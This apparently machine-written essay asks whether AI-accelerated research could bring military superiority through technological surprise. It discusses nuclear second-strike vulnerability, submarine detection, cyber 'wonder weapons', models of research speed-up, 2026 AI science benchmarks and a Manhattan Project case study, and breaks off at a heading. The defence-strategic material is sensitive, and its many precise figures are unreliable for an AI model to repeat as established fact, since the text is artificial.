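# AI-accelerated science and technological surprise as a route to military superiority

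## The argument that faster research could bring military superiority

Technological surprise is a military effect that a rival did not expect and cannot readily counter, because it relies on technology the rival did not know about or did not take seriously. Since 2024, several writers on strategy have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could produce such surprise on an unprecedented scale. In their account, AI systems would take over much of the work of scientists and engineers, and decades of progress in military technology would arrive within a few years. The state with the best AI would then have weapons, defenses, sensors or codebreaking that its rivals could neither foresee nor counter in time. Whether this could happen depends partly on what AI can do. As with earlier military technologies, it also depends on how long armed forces take to turn a discovery into something they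 can fight with, and how long the advantage lasts once rivals have seen it.

### Surprise about weapons and surprise about attacks

*This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (Cancian, 2018) distinguishes surprise attack from surprise in technology, doctrine and diplomacy. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States expected war with Japan but misjudged where Japan would attack. The Soviet Union expected war with Germany sooner or later but misjudged when it would start. In 1950 American commanders could see that China was able to enter the Korean War but not why it would. These countries were wrong mainly about place, time or motive, and after the initial shock they could fight on with the kinds of weapons they already had. A state surprised by a new technology has a harder task, because it must work out what was used against it and then invent, build or copy a response.

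The National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026), part of a study for the US Army, uses the Defense Intelligence Agency's four categories of technological surprise: a true breakthrough (stealth aircraft), the unveiling of secret work (the British machine that broke the German Enigma cipher), progress that comes sooner than expected (British radar in 1940), and a new use of equipment that everyone has (the German panzer divisions that overran France). The argument about AI relies mostly on the third category. Planners already know that better submarine sensors and missile interceptors are possible in principle, but they would be surprised to face them thirty years early.

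A government can also be surprised by progress that experts have been following. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked Washington in 2025 with its R1 model. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because publications, patents and commercial activity had shown that China was catching up. Policymakers had not been talking often enough to the people who followed these signs.

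### Six links in a chain

Laid out step by step, the argument needs six things to be true:

1. AI speeds up research in a field that matters to armed forces.
2. That research yields a discovery with a military use.
3. The discovery stays hidden, or rivals see it and shrug.
4. The leader tests it, builds it in quantity and gets it to the troops.
5. It works against a rival who has adapted.
6. The rival can neither copy nor counter it in time.

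Fielding means putting a weapon or system into service in useful numbers, with trained crews, supplies and tactics, so one working prototype does not count. Lead time is the time until fielding. A figure for it means little without a starting point, because it may be many years longer if measured from a discovery in physics than from the start of a government program. The window of advantage runs from when the leader fields a new capability to when the rival fields a copy or an effective countermeasure.

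Copies come from fast followers, which are states that reproduce a capability soon after the leader shows or leaks it. A countermeasure is a device, tactic or change of deployment that reduces the effect of a weapon or sensor without copying it. According to Cancian, Japan's Zero fighter gave Japan dominance in the air for about a year in the Second World War, until the Allies developed better aircraft and, as a countermeasure, better tactics.

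Any step from faster research to military superiority can fail. AI might speed up the thinking but not the experiments. A discovery might leak or turn out to have no use. Germany's first gas attacks in the First World War failed at a later step. The attackers had not prepared to exploit the advantage before their victims found countermeasures, so the effects stayed local. Cancian thinks technological surprise between great powers usually does not win the war, with nuclear weapons the one exception.

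Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links has an 80 percent chance of holding. The whole chain then has about a 26 percent chance of holding (0.8 to the sixth power). Proponents can fairly reply that a state with AI working in every field would pursue many discoveries at once. With ten independent discoveries at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent. But the ten are not independent, because all of them would fail if AI did not speed up research much, if the state's weapons-buying system were slow, or if a spy worked in the main laboratory.

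Eight cases test these links. The atomic bomb and secret codebreaking concern secrecy, while radar and the drones over Ukraine concern countermeasures. The stealth aircraft of 1991 concern what a large technological gap can do in battle, and AI's discoveries about encryption concern how far a result can be from its use. In the last two cases, missile defense and the search for submarines and mobile launchers, the argument depends on advances that have not yet been made.

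### Three versions of the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of this argument. He argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest human scientists, would give whoever leads in it a "decisive military advantage". He grants that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic weapons and make up for it in other areas, but argues that billions of automated scientists working on everything at once would put the leader ahead in every area. He expects a century of military progress in under a decade, and thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. Even a lead of months might be decisive, in his view, if AI improves fast enough.

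His most consequential claim is that this advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. He argues that better sensors would find quiet submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and missile defense would improve dramatically. These advances would undermine the rival's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and be used to retaliate.

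In missile defense, the cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to offset each additional dollar the attacker spends. If that amount is three dollars, an attacker of similar wealth can outpace the defense by buying more missiles. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could overcome this disadvantage by producing thousands of interceptors for each missile. Defenders could also hit a missile in its boost phase, the first minutes of flight, while its motors burn and before it releases warheads and decoys.

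Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow progress, but he argues that the advances need not be "godlike" to be decisive. A more serious problem for his argument is his own warning that China could match the United States by stealing the key algorithms, or the trained AI itself, from poorly guarded American laboratories. By his own account, then, the American lead would last only if the laboratories prevented such theft.

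RAND, the American research organization, has produced a narrower version of this argument. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), a summary for the Senate of a paper by Mitre and Joel Predd, describes five problems posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. The first is the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy networks that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy cannot strike back in kind.

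The example is well chosen because software doesn't have to be physically built and can go from discovery to fielding about as quickly as any weapon can. Little can be inferred from it about hardware such as ships. Mitre claims only that AGI "might" do this, and he gives no probability. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, he urged the government to look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon and to have plans ready in case China gets ahead.

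The third version of the argument comes from an AI company, OpenAI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security figures and avoids predictions about dates. Pruet and colleagues worry that current defense plans assume science will keep advancing at its historical pace. The advances they say could upset those plans include stealth coatings, undersea sensing, denser batteries and cryptanalysis, which means reading encrypted messages or weakening a cipher without the key. The list includes attacks on post-quantum cryptography, the encryption designed to resist quantum computers that is now replacing older public-key systems.

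### The submarine illustration

Pruet and colleagues use the Columbia class, the twelve submarines that the United States is building to carry nuclear missiles, to show what faster science would do to a long-lived weapon. The boats' one mission is to stay hidden at sea so that an attacker must always expect retaliation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025), the Navy plans the first patrol for late 2030 or 2031 and wants to buy the last boat in fiscal year 2035. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, puts the boats' service life at 42 years and expects the last one to retire in the mid-2080s. By DOT&E's figure, submarines provide 70 percent of the country's deployable nuclear warheads.

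Now suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing research go ten times faster. It helps to count in research-years, where one research-year is the amount of progress a calendar year brought before AI sped research up. Ten calendar years at ten times the speed make 100 research-years, so in 2040 the field would stand where people once expected it to stand in 2130. In general, with a speed-up of *s* starting in 2030, the field in year *t* has reached the level once due in

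2030 + *s* × (*t* − 2030).

With AI-accelerated research, the science of detecting submarines would be more than four decades beyond what the designers of the Columbia class could have expected the last boat to face at retirement, before that boat had even gone on its first patrol. Pruet and colleagues put the gap at fifty years. They write that nothing in American institutions prepares them for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

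The Department of Defense's *SSBN 826 December 2019 SAR* (2019), an acquisition report on the program, gives the goal of a submarine that remains survivable through 2080. By the same formula, at ten times the speed, the sensing science of 2080 would arrive in 2035, the year the Navy plans to buy the last boat. Even at three times the speed it would arrive around 2047, and at double the speed in 2055, when the youngest submarine would still have about thirty years of service left.

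Research-years measure knowledge, and someone would still have to build the sensors, spread them across an ocean and keep them running. The American side could use its own research-years to develop quieter boats or different patrol patterns. A hundred years of work on one problem may also run into physical limits, after which more research would add very little. The illustration is a good argument against planning on a fixed pace of science, but it is weak as a forecast that submarines will become detectable, and Pruet and colleagues do not offer it as one.

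### Discoveries inside a data center

Science has so far needed many people, who are hard to hide. Pruet and colleagues note that this dependence on human researchers gave rivals "a measure of transparency". They leave open whether AI will now make significant discoveries "in a datacenter with minimal observability", which would weaken the usual signs that warn one state of another's progress.

Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing three months later, lean toward the opposite view. They argue that academic papers, patents and international commerce give ample early warning of new technology, so surprise is now more likely to come from an unplanned use of a technology than from its emergence. But their evidence concerns research done openly, and a company or ministry using an AI system internally need not publish its results. Discoveries that are themselves mathematics or software, such as a break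 in a cipher, are the easiest to hide. A new missile is harder to hide because it has to be flight-tested before anyone can trust it, and other states watch test ranges.

Secrecy is also weak because, as Pruet and colleagues point out, a secret about the physical world is open to anyone clever enough to find it, "or a good enough artificial intelligence". A rival with decent AI might reach the same result without spying. Michael Handel, a scholar of military intelligence, made a similar argument about human research in 1987, in a passage that the National Academies quote. He wrote that if an important weapon is possible, more than one side will develop it at about the same time. Handel concluded that states can avert technological surprise, though the National Academies' committee would say only that they can reduce the risk.

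### The case against

Skeptics argue that testing, production and adoption have usually limited the pace more than discovery, and that rivals keep working in the meantime. Mitre, who also discusses the wonder weapon, cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the view that being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well forces absorb it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the first Columbia-class submarine is running 17 months late. The Navy's explanations include late turbine generators and a late bow section, which faster physics research would not have delivered. Some skeptics also think the belief in a decisive lead is dangerous whether or not it is true. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for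 Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting an "overwhelming and enduring" first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race to AGI, with serious risks for the United States itself.

Much of this dispute is about whether AI will speed up building and testing as well as thinking. Aschenbrenner's scenario of robot factories assumes that it will. Pruet and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the case for a substantial speed-up in the thinking alone was getting stronger by the day, but that there were "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it forward. They called for large studies to measure the effect, and warned that planning on the old pace of research in the meantime only seems conservative.

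## How much AI speeds up research, and what it leaves slow

The boldest forecasts of military superiority assume research many times faster than today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, examine such a speed-up in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that once AI can stand in for human researchers, it will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. By a century of progress they mean the progress we would see by 2125 if technology kept advancing at about the pace of the past hundred years.

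### From more AI to more progress

Their argument starts with the amount of research labor. They measure AI research effort by the number of human remote workers who could make the same research contribution. They estimate that in early 2025 the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, compared with growth of about 4 percent a year in human research effort.

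MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort will match that of the whole human research workforce within two decades, and possibly well within one. They then estimate how much it would grow over the following ten years. In their cautious scenario, a lack of electric power has stopped training runs from growing, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, which still amounts to a ten-million-fold increase over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI systems keep improving the software of their successors, and the increase is a hundred-trillion-fold. They think there is a roughly even chance that such a feedback loop would make AI progress accelerate.

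Ten million times the effort would not bring ten million times the progress. Economists speak of "fishing out": researchers make the easier discoveries early, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more effort. They also speak of "stepping on toes", because a thousand teams working at once duplicate each other and cannot build on results that do not exist yet. Growth models usually put both effects into one equation:

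d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, an effect called "stepping on toes". If φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology falls as *A* rises unless effort keeps growing, an effect called "fishing out". Using a similar model, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or nearly double every year.

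A rough check gives a result in the same range. Suppose λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. The level of technology then depends only on the total effort so far, whatever φ is. With human effort growing 4 percent a year, the next hundred years would use about 1,260 times this year's effort. To fit that much into ten years, effort would have to grow about 850-fold. The answer depends heavily on λ. At 0.5, where doubling the effort yields only 1.4 times the progress, effort would have to grow about 25,000-fold, which is still a small fraction of ten million.

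The argument is probably weaker in its treatment of inputs than in its treatment of diminishing returns. The equation has only one input, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take to be thinking, but research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and experiments that have to run one after another. They acknowledge this and raise the requirement tenfold, to about 10,000-fold, to allow for it. However, they assume the tenfold allowance rather than deriving it from data on how researchers spend their time, and no increase in thinking would be enough if thinking cannot replace an experiment at all.

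### The slow share of a project

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, known as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a faster processor helps when it can do only part of a job. Applied to research, it reads

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of project time that AI can speed up and *s* is how many times faster that share runs.

Suppose AI can make 60 percent of the work in a ten-year project (*p* = 0.6) ten times faster (*s* = 10). Six years of calculation, design and analysis shrink to 0.6 years. The other four years, spent building test pieces and waiting for results, do not change. The project now takes 4.6 years, so it is a little more than twice as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take four years.

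| Share of the work that AI can speed up | Ten-year project, that share ten times faster | Ten-year project, that share instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.1 years |

To make a century of progress in a decade in any one field, AI must be able to speed up at least 90 percent of the work, no matter how capable it is. The same requirement applies to the idea that undersea sensing might advance ten times faster and overtake the stealth of the Columbia-class submarines.

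The formula also implies that a laboratory director with plenty of AI would spend additional money on test equipment, because experiments take up 87 percent of the 4.6-year project. Halving the experiment time would save two years, while making the thinking instantaneous would save about seven months.

The formula's main defect is that it treats the two shares as fixed. A team that thinks harder may need fewer experiments, which would shrink the slow share too. Optimists and skeptics mainly disagree about how much it can shrink, and this is partly a question of measurement.

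### What the measurements of 2026 found

The largest effect is in mathematics, where researchers need to build almost nothing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's Claude models. Counterexamples, which a computer can search for by brute force, made up only about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

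Using AI for research can also be cheap. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of these results were full solutions, and estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

It is unclear how much of this matters to an army. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some of the ideas to become useful in practice once people or AI models understand and apply them. Theorems about encryption are the obvious exception, because they can bear directly on systems in daily use.

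Choosing experiments comes closer to what a weapons laboratory does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as picking training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single chip, using at most 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions but without AI help in designing the experiments. The best human attempt on each problem set the standard.

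The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months. But in the same study, the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, has doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easy checking. An engineer who can run only two flight tests a year learns much more slowly than someone whose experiment finishes overnight.

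Models do less well at judging which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues put human agreement at 77 percent. The researchers' preferences are only a proxy for which project would have turned out better, so this is weaker evidence than TasteVal, where actual results determined the right answer.

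Surveys and usage records cover science as a whole. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours makes a scientist about 1.2 times as fast. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. This is what we would expect from the formula, since faster early steps leave more work waiting for the later ones.

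The sample probably overstates AI's benefits, because Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels, where heavy users may be overrepresented. The hours are also self-reported. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

AI companies' usage records show the same pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classifies 207,000 research sessions by field and task. According to a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes up nearly 29 percent of research time but only about 12 percent of the sessions. Scientists hardly use Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. At OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading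 and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Of the scientists who answered their survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

The Anthropic economists also ran scenarios, which they do not offer as forecasts. In statistics and computer science, today's AI could roughly double research output, and automating every non-physical step could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. Under the bottleneck formula, that ceiling would mean physical steps take up about 6 or 7 percent of the work. So even in two of the least physical sciences, automating all the non-physical steps would beat the tenfold mark by only 50 to 60 percent.

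### Materials, physics and engineering

Weapons depend more on these fields than on number theory, but the public results of 2026 are much thinner there. According to an October notice in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 found two candidates for a magnetic semiconductor that works at room temperature. Someone still has to make these candidates, measure them, and then find a way to produce them in quantity.

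In physics, AI has done best at exact calculation. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for such calculations, which he describes in *Claude-shaped science* (2026). Claude found links to similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first these links were often correct but not very interesting, and Schwartz needed specialists in each field to steer the tool toward questions they cared about. He also observes that many academic scientists feel a disconnect between the models' famous successes and their own results with them.

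AI is getting good at improving scientific software, which matters for engineering because so much design work relies on simulation. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding*, agents had up to 12 hours to improve programs that already worked, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 tasks. Faster code lets an aircraft designer try more wing shapes in a week, but it does not by itself make the simulation match a real wing more closely.

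In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, to begin the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI across the national laboratories. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which is far short of a tenfold increase. What the weapons laboratories achieve with AI may be secret, so the lack of published results there is only weak evidence about how much AI has sped up their work.

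### The objection from Kapoor and Narayanan

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that speeding up research tasks speeds up science much. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially for decades, while progress has stayed level or slowed by many measures. They conclude that science did not lack output, and they think the bottleneck is human understanding, because scientists have to absorb new results, notice when a theory is no longer productive and find a better one. They compare giving scientists AI tools to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the traffic jam. The tools might even slow progress by burying good ideas under routine papers and keeping researchers working within theories they should abandon.

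Some later evidence fits this worry. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. None of the models proposed on its own that an effect might be absent, which human scientists do more freely. Across 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of no effect became much rarer and the range of ideas narrowed after the release of ChatGPT, though the timing does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause. Newer reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas than older models, which answer without reasoning first and kept producing near-copies of the same few ideas.

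The objection is strong against anyone who measures progress in papers, but weaker against a weapons program, which needs a device that works and can often do without a theory of why. If an AI finds a coating that absorbs radar, and the coating passes its tests, the air force can use it before physicists understand it. The mathematical results of 2026 are also a difficulty for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because AI solved problems that mathematicians had long thought important. The bottleneck they describe remains wherever somebody has to choose which of a thousand plausible designs to try on the one available test stand, and the results on judging proposals suggest that AI is not yet a reliable guide there.

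Optimists reply that the slow share of research can shrink. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many physical experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics. They add that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human labor on designing the best ones and analyzing the data as fully as possible. Robots would later run the laboratories.

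If AI chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, as in TasteVal, and this carried over to physical tests, the earlier example of a ten-year project with four years of experiments would take about 2.3 years instead of 4.6. If automated laboratories also ran each remaining experiment twice as fast, the project would take about a year and a half. That would be nearly seven times faster than the original ten years, but still less than a tenfold speedup.

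Neither assumption is safe outside computing. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Simulation is also limited by how slowly data can be collected. Engineers trust a simulation where past measurements have confirmed it, but a weapon that would surprise a rival is likely to fall outside that range.

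MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields might together supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all. That may be true of civilization as a whole, but a navy hunting submarines needs progress in one particular field. Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the leader in AI would be ahead in every area of military technology holds only if the slow fields speed up too.

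### Where thinking sets the pace, and where experiments do

Of the advances that worry Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI, only cryptanalysis can be done entirely on a computer, because an attack on a cipher is mathematical and can be tested by calculation. Finding holes in an enemy's software is nearly as quick, provided the attacker has a copy to practice on. Some of the work on sensors is too, because better methods of picking a faint signal out of noise can run on old radar and sonar recordings. In these areas AI could plausibly speed up well over 90 percent of the research, and a rival could reasonably fear a tenfold acceleration.

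Aircraft and missile design falls between these cases. Simulation already covers much of the work on shape, structure and radar reflection, and AI can search among designs far faster than people can. Engine trials, wind tunnel tests and flight tests are still needed, and they tend to come late, when an unexpected result sends designers back to an earlier stage. Such a project might well resemble the 60 percent example, with a speed-up of two to four times depending on how many tests better planning can remove.

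Progress in stealth coatings, denser batteries and rocket propellants depends mostly on experiment. AI can propose a thousand compounds in an afternoon, but a laboratory then has to make them and find out whether they crack in the cold, catch fire or lose their properties after a year in salt air. Some of these tests take a year because they measure the effects of a year's exposure. In undersea sensing, software for analyzing sound can improve in weeks, but a new kind of detector needs trials at sea, in different waters and seasons, preferably against submarines whose crews are trying to hide.

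## The atomic bomb, from fission to the Soviet copy

The atomic bomb began as a laboratory finding, and within six years an industry of more than 125,000 people was working on it. Historians know its dates in detail, so we can estimate how much of the time went into thinking and how much into experiments and factories. Most of the American dates come from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), a short history for the US Department of Energy. The last column below is simplified, because the work overlapped.

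| Interval | Months | What took most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission (December 1938) to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum (March 1940) | 15 | Theory, and the measurements it needed |
| Memorandum to the British MAUD report (July 1941) | 16 | Experiments and committee reviews |
| MAUD report to Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants (December 1942) | 17 | Experiments, choosing among processes, reaching a decision |
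| Approval to the Trinity test (July 1945) | 31 | Building and repairing the plants |
| Trinity to the first Soviet test (August 1949) | 49 | Soviet uranium supply and reactors |

### From fission to a bomb on paper

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron can split into two lighter nuclei. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists soon wondered whether such a chain reaction could make a bomb. Enrico Fermi, who was studying chain reactions in New York, saw "little likelihood" of it in 1939. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235, which can, makes up only 0.7 percent, and no chemical process can separate the two.

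Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had much of the theory by the autumn of 1939. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He put no numbers into it because physicists knew the key quantities only roughly. Around February 1940, his colleague Otto Frisch asked him what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, the two predicted an explosion equal to that of about 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy life across the center of a big city. According to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), their estimate of the critical mass was far too low, but their analysis was fundamentally sound.

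Faster thinking would have helped a great deal at this stage, because an AI system could have put rough numbers into Peierls's formula on the day he wrote it down. But it could not have confirmed the result, since nobody had enough enriched uranium to test how uranium-235 behaved with the fast neutrons a bomb needs.

Britain's MAUD Committee followed up the idea, and its draft report reached Washington in July 1941. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in about two years, but it took four. American reviewers under the physicist Arthur Compton had advised in May that a bomb was not possible before 1945. They were right about the date, although they had considered only slow neutrons, which would probably have produced a feeble explosion.

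The US government's first spending on uranium, in February 1940, was $6,000. The MAUD report later gave Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, the specific plan he lacked. In August 1942 the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. On December 1, General Leslie Groves, the project's head, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day, and President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28.

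### A project that was mostly factories

A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium-238. The Manhattan Project separated uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, with 63 percent going to Oak Ridge, 21 percent to Hanford, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that nearly three-quarters of the total went to plant, which probably means construction and large one-time purchases, and the rest to operations.

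The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos. Because turnover was so high, about half a million people had worked on the project by the end of the war, Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that if there had been only scientists, "there also would be no atomic bomb". Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, never moved from laboratory work to industrial production, and Wellerstein thinks this mattered much more than any gap in German physics.

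The factories were necessary because the two kinds of uranium differ in weight by just over one percent. One method bent a beam of uranium atoms with a magnet, so that the lighter atoms curved more sharply and landed in a separate collector. A single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to produce one gram of uranium-235 this way. Oak Ridge therefore used hundreds of much larger machines. Their magnets needed so much wire that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to replace scarce copper.

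To save time, Groves skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. In December 1943 he had to shut down the first set of magnets at Oak Ridge because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted the coils. A second plant pumped uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, but for most of 1943 and 1944 nobody could make a good enough barrier. At Hanford, the first big reactor shut down on its own in September 1944, about two days after starting, because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing its neutrons. DuPont's engineers solved the problem by loading uranium into spare tubes that some scientists had criticized as overly cautious. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on February 2, 1945.

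### What faster thinking would have saved

Suppose AI had reduced the first two intervals in the table, from fission to the MAUD report, to nothing. The path from fission to Trinity would have taken 48 months instead of 79, about 1.6 times as fast, and the first test would have come in December 1942. But this assumes that the US government would have spent billions of dollars based on a calculation at the start of 1939, when the country was at peace. The actual saving would probably have been smaller.

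Better bomb design would have saved little time during the last 31 months. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. Its designers fixed the design in February 1945, and according to *Little Boy*, an account of its development, everything but the uranium was ready at the beginning of May. The last of the uranium was not ready until July 24, and an American bomber dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on August 6. There was no test explosion beforehand, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* attributes to confidence in the design and the lack of spare material.

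The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would pick up an isotope, plutonium-240, that could set off a gun-type bomb too early. Measurements on reactor-made samples confirmed the problem, and in July 1944 the laboratory dropped the plutonium gun in favor of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Project leaders approved an implosion design in March 1945, plutonium began arriving in quantity in May, and the Trinity test followed on July 16. Faster design work could probably have brought the test forward by two months at most.

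Better ideas for the plants would have saved more time. A brilliant chemist, human or artificial, might have found a working barrier a year sooner. The project also gave up on gas centrifuges in November 1942 because the test models kept breaking, although centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. Groves did not learn until April 1944 that a Navy process called thermal diffusion could produce slightly enriched uranium to feed the other plants. Workers would still have had to build the plants, but if such improvements had saved another year, the path from fission to Trinity would have taken about 36 months, a little under half the actual time.

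### A proven weapon and a small stockpile

By August 1945 the United States had shown that both designs worked, but it had very few bombs for several years. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official figures. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher ones.

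| Year | Official count | NRDC count, end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

From 1946 on, each official figure falls between two successive NRDC figures, so the official counts may come from the middle of the year. Both series show that the stockpile grew slowly at first. Little more than a month after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the stockpile passed the lower number between 1948 and 1949 and the higher one between 1951 and 1952.

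Part of the delay came from changed priorities after the war. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes how the scientists who had built and assembled the bombs began returning to civilian jobs. Wellerstein writes that Groves's organization decayed while Congress dithered over its future. With wartime urgency the United States would surely have built more bombs, so these numbers reflect more than technical difficulty.

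The length of the American advantage is hard to put a figure on. The first Soviet test came just over four years after Hiroshima, but the United States had hardly fielded the bomb before 1948, and a single test did not give the Soviet Union a nuclear force.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

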